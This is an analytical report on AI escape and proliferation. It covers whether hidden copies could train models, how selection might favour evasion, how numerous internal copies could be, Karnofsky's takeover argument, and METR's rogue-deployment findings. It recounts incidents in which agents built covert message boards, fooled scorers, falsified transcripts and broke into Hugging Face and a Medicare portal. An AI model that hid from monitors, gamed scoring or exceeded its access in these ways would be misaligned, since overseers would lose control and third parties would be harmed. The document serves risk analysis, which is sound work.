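The runs so far had willing participants, published software and operators who could fix problems. A hidden population of copies would lack much of this and would usually have worse hardware. The reported speed and efficiency of the Pluralis-8B run imply that its pool of machines had a combined rated speed of only about 40 H100s. To match the thousand rented H100s used in earlier examples, a population would need about 25 pools of that size, or about 40 after accounting for their lower efficiency. Even those thousand H100s would take decades to repeat a frontier training run.

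The population would also have to keep those machines busy for weeks. An owner might not notice a mostly idle copy but would be more likely to notice a graphics card running at full power day and night. The network traffic could be just as noticeable. At the compressed size calculated above, a participant in the Covenant-72B run would upload about 130 gigabytes and download 2.5 terabytes every day. Outside experts thought that even a single transfer of hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably attract attention.

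Central services are another weakness. In Agora, one program admits new machines and assigns them to parts of the model. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, hosts the services that monitor the run and save its progress. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage. A company or government could shut down services like these. Copies of an AI system could run their own services and keep spares, but every machine would need a way to find them, and an investigator who captured one machine could look for that information on it.

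Agora's training held up well as machines joined and left, and in smaller tests it got noticeably worse only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging. But its participants left at different times for unrelated reasons, while defenders who found a flaw in a hidden network might remove a large part of it in a day. They might also keep some captured machines running and send false updates. The Covenant-72B run guarded against bad updates by testing samples of them on real text and limiting how much any one participant could change the model. A hidden network would need similar checks, which would use some of its compute.

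Copies of one system would have some advantages over strangers. If they shared the same aims, they would not need payment and could all install new software at once. They could also work on the training method itself, as the open projects' engineers did. But these advantages would not give them more chips. With a few hundred good chips, a hidden population could plausibly fine-tune a model with tens of billions of weights, or slowly train one from scratch that was years behind the frontier. Nothing so far suggests that it could train a model better than the frontier system that had escaped.

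An escaped system might do better by letting willing people carry out the training. Epoch AI points out that training over the internet limits what governments can regulate if their rules depend on watching large data centres. Open projects could therefore continue during a pause that covered only those data centres, and the escaped system could use the models these projects released.

An escaped system could even start such a project itself. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, who needed no approval to join and were rewarded through a blockchain. With enough money, an escaped system might attract similar participants who did not know who was paying them. The training would then take place in public, on machines whose owners had agreed to it, and investigators would have to find out who was paying.

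## Whether selection among copies would produce improvement

Training a better model on scattered machines takes deliberate work and a lot of hardware. Natural selection might improve a population of copies without any plan, because it requires only that some copies leave more descendants than others. Segerie relied on this when he argued that selection among escaped agents would favour self-preservation. Whether selection would also make them more capable depends on how copies come to differ and which differences help a copy multiply.

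### Whether AI copies meet the conditions

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply to AI the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population have to differ from one another, the differences have to affect how many offspring each member leaves, and the offspring have to inherit those differences.

AI copies could easily meet the last two conditions, since a copy has its parent's weights, and one that finds more money or machines can start more copies. Variation is harder to get. Living cells make occasional errors when they copy DNA, which supply new variants, but a computer can check a copied file against the original and send it again if the two differ. If a thousand exact copies compete and ten survive, the next generation is the same as the last. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as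 marginal cases of natural selection for this reason. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) also argues that modern AI systems do not naturally produce heritable variation, so designers who want it have to add mutation.

Copies could still come to differ in ways that their own copies would inherit:

- An agent could edit the text files that hold its instructions and memory. This costs almost nothing.
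- It could fine-tune its weights, which takes far more compute and risks damaging abilities it already has.
- It could switch to a different underlying model, such as a newer open-weight release.
- It could add tools or combine tools from several other agents.

Sharing tools between agents weakens the link between parents and offspring. A useful tool could spread through a whole population even if the agent that wrote it left no descendants. Boudry and Friederich point out that when innovations pass freely between family lines, natural selection has less influence over which ones last.

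### The Price equation and a worked example

Biologists use the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Let *z* be the value of some trait in a parent, *w* the number of copies it leaves, and *δ* the difference between the parent's trait and the average trait of its copies. The average trait in the population then changes in one generation by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × *δ*)/*w̄*,

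where a bar means an average, Cov means covariance and E means the average over all parents. The first term is selection. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is transmission, which covers everything that changes between parent and copy.

Suppose 1% of agents carry an edit that lets them leave 1.1 copies each per generation, while the rest leave one. Let *z* be 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest, so its average is the carriers' share of the population. If every copy inherits the edit exactly, the second term is zero. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99/1.001, or about 0.001, so the carriers' share rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

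The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so the carriers make up half the population after *n* generations, where

1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, so *n* = ln 99/ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The worm in the Toronto experiment did not evolve, but in some runs it reached seven generations in seven days. At that pace, 48 generations would take about seven weeks, or two days at one copy an hour, which Palisade's agents could manage. If only one agent in a million carried the edit at first, the edit would need about 145 generations to spread to half of the agents.

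Faulty inheritance could stop the edit from spreading. If a fraction *u* of the carriers' copies lose the edit, it spreads from a low level only if 1.1 × (1 − *u*) is greater than one, so *u* must be below about 9%. Agents that constantly rewrite their own instructions might lose useful edits faster than selection could spread them.

Selection can also push a population's average rate of unauthorised copying above a safety limit while each agent's own rate stays fixed, as Cadotte (2026) shows in *Evolutionary AI Control*. For example, suppose ordinary agents make 1% of their copies without permission and a faster-growing variant makes 20%. The population's average rises from 1.2% when the variant makes up 1% of agents to 10.5% when it makes up half. A developer who retested each type separately would find no change in either.

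### Spreading and hiding compared with general capability

In the Price equation, *z* can be any trait. Selection increases traits associated with leaving more copies, which might include skill at research but might equally be needing little compute or being able to avoid detection.

Selection among copies could favour cheaper models over more capable ones. For example, an agent might be able to run on either of two models. The weaker model costs $10 a day to run and earns $12, while the stronger one costs $19 and earns $20. The stronger model therefore leaves only $1 a day for making copies, compared with $2 for the weaker one. Selection would favour the weaker model until the stronger one could earn more than $21 a day.

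A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay about self-copying agents, expected selection to favour large numbers of poorly funded copies for another reason. Current agents are bad at keeping their money. A parent with enough cryptocurrency to pay for 500 million tokens could give it all to one copy or divide it among a hundred. If someone tricks one of the hundred out of its share, the other 99 can still pay for five million tokens each while they look for an income.

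Attempts to remove the copies would also select for evasion. Suppose 100,000 copies are at large, 1% of them are unusually good at hiding, and each sweep by defenders removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. After three sweeps, if no copies reproduce in the meantime, 99 ordinary copies and 125 evasive ones are left. The defenders have removed 99.8% of the population, but most of the remaining copies are evasive. The same commenter compared this to antibiotic resistance and warned against starting a removal campaign that would stop before every copy was gone.

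None of these pressures would make an agent better at designing AI. General capability would spread if it gained agents more resources than it used, for instance by letting them find new software flaws or earn money from difficult work. Even then, the underlying model would limit how much agents could improve by editing only their text files. They could improve further by switching to a stronger model, but selection would only spread that improvement after a developer had produced it through training.

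### Selection compared with gradient-based training

Most AI training uses gradients. A gradient shows how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the model's error. By the rule of thumb used earlier, calculating this for all the weights at once and updating them takes only about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text.

Selection among copies yields much less information per trial than gradient descent does. The number of copies an agent leaves is a single score that combines the effects of all its differences from other agents. A population would need 14 billion variants to measure the effect of each weight separately in a model with 14 billion weights. Selection can work with far fewer variants if each one changes many weights at once, but the scores then provide little information about which changes helped.

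*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) argues that gradient training of a very large network is itself a kind of variation and selection, because the network starts with many random structures and training strengthens some of them. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) adds that gradient training cannot introduce new variation without disturbing some of what the network has already learned, whereas organisms can generate variation where they need it. Selection can also act on things that have no gradient, such as a paragraph of instructions, a choice of tools or whether an agent survived. Selection would therefore probably improve a population's instructions and tools more than its weights.

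Agents that can reason could improve deliberately instead of waiting for random changes that happen to help. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population might adapt after its environment changes. In the paper's model, each agent inherits a probability of choosing one of two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. Under Darwinian evolution, the probability never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as better-suited lineages outgrow the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, agents also learn from experience and pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, agents generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

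If learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if few agents start with the right behaviour. More variants always help the agent-directed population, but with diminishing returns. Even on the easiest problems, the gain grows roughly as 2 log *n* for *n* variants, so going from ten variants to a hundred only doubles it.

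This speed depends on agents testing their variants against the right target. Lo and Zhao find that with the wrong target, more search takes the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. For example, escaped agents that judged every edit by the money it earned might become richer and easier to catch. Natural selection could eventually correct the mistake, because the agents that defenders caught would leave no copies, but Lo and Zhao warn that the correction may be slow.

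An agent that designs and tests its own variants is improving itself deliberately, so the compute limits described earlier apply. Undirected selection would matter most among agents too weak to redesign themselves well.

### Hendrycks's argument and his critics

Selection might also shape AIs that never escape. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries will decide which AIs people copy and which they abandon. Users will create variation by adapting AIs to many purposes, and developers will imitate whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects this process to favor selfish AIs. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options and will tend to do better. Over time, AIs that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched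 off would displace the others, even if some developers built safe ones.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls any trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, so an AI can be selfish without having a motive. By that definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors has behaved selfishly.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think Hendrycks infers too much from them. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and it has produced obedient animals because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, with nobody choosing the parents. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare present AI systems to domesticated animals. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want helpful products, and companies would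 probably leave a model that showed signs of dominance out of the next release. They argue that commercial competition need not change this, since airlines compete fiercely and flying has become safer.

Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated does not mean safe. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army might select AIs for lethality. AI is also harder to inspect than an aircraft and has many more ways to fail. A capable AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain its selfishness. This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary argument but does not reduce the danger from deception.

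In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

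One objection to the comparison with domestication is that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect who is in control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that decades of selection have made chess computers far better than human players without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so the example is weak evidence about an agent that can write software and use the internet.

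They also argued that many people can now copy and modify open-weight models, which looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of breeders are still breeders, and that their different tastes make it less likely that all AIs would develop in one direction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

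Both sides think AIs that reproduced without human control would be dangerous. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. But people wrote and updated most of those viruses, so their history is weak evidence about replicators that could devise changes for themselves.

Richard Ngo's objection to autonomous replication also applies to such a population, though he did not direct it at Hendrycks. Escaped agents that improved by selection would still have to keep pace with companies that have far more compute. Selection might make them very hard to remove without bringing them closer to the frontier. Hendrycks's own scenario avoids this objection because the AIs he describes have their owners' resources and consent.

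### What researchers have observed

Artificial-life experiments provide the clearest cases of digital evolution without a human judge. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations. Boudry reports that parasites appeared, then parasites of those parasites, along with deception and arms races. This supports the view that open competition between replicators can produce selfish behaviour. But the programs evolved inside a sandbox, and becoming a better parasite in Tierra is very different from becoming better at science.

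Evolutionary coding agents produce useful gains, but people choose what counts as success. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, described earlier, coding tests chosen by the designers largely determine which agents have offspring, so Boudry considers it breeding. Lo and Zhao place FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve programs, in the same family. They also see a resemblance in OpenAI's September 2026 search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, in which roughly 10,000 agents shared findings and built on promising ones. These are all designed searches that run on a developer's machines and stop when the developer wishes.

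Self-copying "personalities" could come closer to evolution in the wild. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools. What distinguishes one agent from another is about 50 kilobytes of text files, which hold its instructions and memory. To copy itself, an agent would rent a server, download OpenClaw, transfer those files and start the program. It could keep using a company's model over the internet, so it would not need to move any weights, which for a large model would be more than a million times the size of the files.

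Mutation would be just as easy, since an agent changes its personality whenever it adds a line to the files. Two agents could also merge by combining their files. But the essay describes a threat its author expects rather than one already observed. In March 2026 the author put the chance of serious harm that year below 20%, excluding scams started by people. One commenter thought there was an even chance of seeing such replicators by the end of the year.

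| Case | What varies | What decides which versions continue | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tierra** | Small self-copying programs | Competition for memory and processing time | Evolution in a sandbox |
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | The agent's code | Coding tests chosen by people | Designed search |
| **FunSearch and AlphaEvolve** | Programs that solve a set problem | Scores on that problem | Designed search |
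| **Palisade and Toronto experiments** | No evolved differences | Whether a copy could break in and start | Replication on test machines |
| **Self-copying personalities** | Instructions and memory | Money, hosting and avoiding removal | Forecast |

None of the cases in the table involves a population of AI agents evolving in the wild. Müller and colleagues concede that the self-replication seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

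Selection might produce improvement even if the first agents to escape spread poorly. Cadotte compares them to a virus that passes poorly between people but keeps arriving from animals, which gives it repeated chances to adapt. Suppose each escaped agent leaves 0.8 copies on average, so that every outbreak dies out after about four further copies. If one copy in a thousand has a change that raises the average to 1.1, such a change will appear about once in 250 outbreaks. With random variation in the number of copies each agent leaves, most of these improved variants would still die out while rare, but about 18% would establish themselves, or roughly one for every 1,400 outbreaks. These rates are invented, but they show why repeated failed escapes could matter more than any single one.

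To detect the change, an investigator would need records of descent as well as a count of copies. According to Cadotte, evidence of Darwinian evolution in a deployed population would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. An investigator might compare agents with and without a particular edit, running the same underlying model on similar machines. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds that regulators can use to decide when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. They argue that without such thresholds, regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems.

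## How many copies can run without any escape

When METR's researchers defined autonomous replication and adaptation in 2023, they imagined thousands or millions of escaped copies running for years. A developer that can train a model can also run a very large number of copies of it, so a system can become that numerous without escaping. A copy here means one running agent with its own instructions and memory. Many copies can share one set of weights on the same chips, so a developer can start another without moving the model.

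### From a training run to a number of copies

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The developer's chips must together perform 5.79 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, the figure used in earlier examples, the developer needs about 145,000 chips.

Suppose also that the finished model uses 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which means it has about 200 billion active weights, and that each copy produces 100 tokens a second. One copy then needs 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, and the same chips can run

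5.79 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.4 million copies at once.

The number is so high because training requires processing an enormous amount of text in a short time. In this example, the chips process about 48 million tokens a second during training. Inference takes a third as much computation per token, so the same chips could in principle generate about 145 million tokens a second afterwards.

Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. If they were only a tenth as efficient as in training, they could run about 145,000 copies, or one per chip. The number of copies also depends heavily on the size of the model.

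| Active weights | Copies, if inference uses chips as well as training does | Copies, if it uses them a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1.4 million | 145,000 |
| 1 trillion | 290,000 | 29,000 |
| 2.5 trillion | 116,000 | 11,600 |

The first row gives a high estimate of the number of copies, because a model with 200 billion active weights would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer might train a small model on that many tokens to make it cheap to use, but could run fewer copies of a larger model.

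Copies also work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so 145,000 copies work as many hours as about 600,000 people who each work 40. How much they accomplish in those hours depends on the model.

A developer would rarely devote all these chips to one purpose, since it also needs them to run experiments, serve customers and develop its next model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Agents working inside a company therefore compete with paying customers for chips.

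### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could take over through numbers alone, even if none of them was more capable than a person. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and assumes that it takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The compute for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million copies for about a year each.

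Karnofsky notes that 300 million is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that the copies could start from that number and grow to billions by earning money to rent more hardware and doing research on running AI more cheaply. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

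The training run in the worked example is far smaller than Karnofsky's. Its compute could run about 400,000 copy-years, roughly 800 times fewer than his figure, and 1.4 million copies is about 0.03% of the working-age population he uses. His argument therefore does not yet apply to hardware on this scale unless the copies can multiply their own resources many times over and match a human remote worker at nearly everything.

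People could presumably switch off the servers, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he does not find it very comforting. In his scenario, the AIs behave well while companies build more of them and look for what he calls a "headquarters", a place where people cannot shut them down. Human allies might rent servers for them, or a government might protect them. The AIs might also use a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work. Karnofsky describes these routes as speculative examples.

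Most of the routes put some copies outside the developer's control, so the scenario could still end in proliferation. But by then there would already be many AIs, and they would need outside machines mainly to protect against a shutdown.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people limit human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power. He describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies, recruit some people and rent large amounts of hardware that no other AI was using. Escape is therefore a bigger part of the danger when developers run few copies than when they run many. Karnofsky discussed this again a year later in a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, which has a chapter on an "AI population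 explosion".

### Numbers that developers have reported

According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is about 2% of the 1.4 million copies in the worked example, or about a fifth of the lower figure of 145,000. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, about ten times the Anthropic figure.

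The number of agents is only a rough guide to how much hardware they use. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. Agents may spend some of that time on long reasoning and some waiting for a program to finish, which needs very little compute. The count also leaves out agents on other internal platforms and everything customers run.

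Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. If that count excludes background agents, the full ratio would be higher.

All these figures come from Anthropic itself. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor measures like these.

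### When many copies act together

If 30,000 agents are each working on a separate task, they are a large workforce, and people still decide what it does. Karnofsky's argument also requires the AIs to coordinate against people, which he takes as a premise. He suggests that they could email one another, which explains how they might communicate but not why they would agree.

Exact copies start out more likely to agree because they have the same weights. But different instructions can give them conflicting goals, and if Salib is right about self-referential goals, each copy might care mainly about its own results. A large conspiracy would need nearly complete agreement. Suppose each copy that learns of a plan has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. The plan then has a 37% chance of staying secret among 1,000 copies, but less than 1% among 5,000.

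Agents can communicate even when their developer does not intend it. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and hundreds of them joined the attack. Agents in larger groups would have more trouble keeping up with one another. If each of 30,000 agents posted a 100-token update every hour, each would have three million tokens to read per hour, about eight times as many as it could write in that time at 100 tokens a second. They would need something like managers to summarise the updates and decide which agents should see them.

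At present, people do much of that work. Wilmers and colleagues report that human attention now limits what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so staff now build tools to keep track of the agents. A population of agents with aims of its own would have to divide up the work without human help, and it would need good judgement about strategy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

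More copies would not necessarily improve that judgement, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging the opinions of *n* copies is only as good as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent opinions, and a million are worth ten. The limit applies to judgement and not to labour, since a million copies can still do a million different jobs.

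Correlated behavior could also make a population of copies more dangerous. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against its developer in some unusual situation, and 30,000 copies encounter it. If the copies respond independently, about 30 will turn. If they all respond the same way, there is a 0.1% chance that all 30,000 turn at once, and otherwise none do. The average is 30 in both cases, but the second is far more serious. Copies that respond alike might also be able to coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do.

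The same uniformity helps a developer test its model, because findings from one copy should apply to the rest. But the test has to include the situation that causes the problem.

### What an escape would add

A misaligned model inside a developer could have a very large number of copies without paying for anything or breaking any rule, because the developer wants them for its own work. At the rental prices used earlier, the 145,000 chips in the worked example would cost an escaped system $3.2–3.8 billion a year. Matching the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform could take 3,000 to 30,000 chips, which would cost roughly $70 million to $800 million a year. This weakens the common argument that escaped copies are the more serious hazard because there could be so many of them.

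An AI worm as widespread as WannaCry might still outnumber the copies that run without any escape. But most of the machines it reached could run only a small model, if any, so each copy of the worm would be much less capable.

An escape makes copies independent of the developer. Escaped copies can choose their own tasks, and some may survive when others are shut down, whereas copies on the developer's machines do the tasks that staff give them, and the company can stop them all. A hidden loop using 5% of the chips in the worked example could also choose its own tasks and run between about 7,000 and 72,000 copies, but only until the company found it.

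### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, provides the most direct evidence on whether agents could start such a loop. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR assessed the agents these companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, rather than evaluating a single model before its release.

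METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment could withstand the company's attempts to stop it. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but did not have the means to make it highly robust.

The report's summary calls such a deployment "small" and the progress report calls it "minimal", but neither gives a number of agents. METR thought the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. A minimal rogue deployment is therefore probably one that could run for a while if nobody was looking for it.

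METR's evidence about agents' motives is also consistent with something more limited than a takeover. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that starts a rogue deployment to complete a task might have no reason to continue it afterwards.

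METR described the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to hold companies robustly accountable. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, and it could redact that information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies could not veto the report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

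In May, METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second report covering several companies appears to have come out by late November. METR has published narrower work since then:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one company's account of its own risks and worked only from that account.
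- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, but it concerns how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
- Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models that are already public and found that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

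None of the three repeats the test across companies, so METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust still applies only to agents from early 2026.

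## Which hazard would be noticed in time

METR thought that a company looking for a large rogue deployment would find it, but a company needs a reason to look. Some writers therefore compare the two hazards by how much warning each would give. Weak replicators have to use other people's computers, so they might cause visible trouble long before they could cause a catastrophe. A system could improve itself a great deal inside a developer while few or no people noticed.

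### The warning-shot argument

In an earlier example, a copy had to try about 3,000 machines to produce one new copy. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 leads the machine's owner to investigate. Producing ten new copies would take about 30,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one investigation would be about 95%. A system improving in its developer's data centre makes no such attempts, because it already has chips to run on.

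A more capable replicator would need fewer attempts and would hide them better, so a warning is most likely while the copies are still weak. The 2026 forecast about rogue agents even suggested that such agents might reduce existential risk. According to the forecast, people would get practice against a clever nonhuman opponent and would work harder on safety, which they tend to neglect until a danger is close.

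A warning shot is a limited, visible incident that leads people to act before a larger one. Someone has to see the incident, trace it to its cause, understand why it happened and then act. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed about 41% of the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on this argument comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so this was not proliferation. But some of their activity affected another company and some was visible only to OpenAI, so we can roughly compare how each kind was noticed.

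The activity inside OpenAI began first. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using the board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed, and the security team's repairs erased it by accident.

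OpenAI then resumed its tests, and the agents soon built a new board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

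Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion into its servers by an autonomous AI system earlier that week. The company had removed the attacker and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI also did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

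Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about five days, while OpenAI took 68 days from the agents' first message to the alert that led to a full investigation. This is only weak evidence that outsiders notice trouble sooner, because a break-in is easier to recognise as dangerous than a note from one agent to another. Hugging Face also had unusually good defences, including language models that screened its security data, and the attackers left more than 17,000 recorded events.

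The limits on the agents' runs also helped to end the attack. By the morning of 12 July, all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had stopped, whereas self-replicating agents might have carried on.

### Tracing and understanding an incident

Hugging Face could see the attack but could not trace it without OpenAI's help. Analyzing the attack was also harder than Hugging Face expected, because commercial AI models refused to process the attackers' commands. It used an open-weight model instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

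Finding out why the agents had attacked took longer and depended on OpenAI's records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

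Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Even those records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. In the cases the team saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the team's report, but the team says the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions.

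OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Escaped copies could be easy to notice but hard to explain, because investigators would have much less evidence. They might recover a copy's instructions and memory from a captured machine, but they would not have its training history unless its developer recognised the model and cooperated.

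### Incidents that the victims missed

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines. When the portal's restrictions blocked some information, the agent got around them and reached non-public files.

TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and emailed a public mailbox at the responsible agency 30 days after that, on 10 September. The Australian public learned of the incident on 24 September, 98 days after the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

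| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion** | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| **Who discovered it** | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, on 11 August |
| **When OpenAI traced it to its agents** | 20 July | 11 August |
| **How the victim learned of it** | From its own monitoring | By email from OpenAI on 10 September |
| **When the public learned of OpenAI's role** | 21 July | 24 September |

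The case reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* weakens the claim that outsiders would notice an AI system on their machines. OpenAI found the intrusion only because it reviewed its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

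A second case went unnoticed for a different reason. Outside researchers found about 17,000 public posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. Hardly anyone was looking at the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, after the discovery, OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

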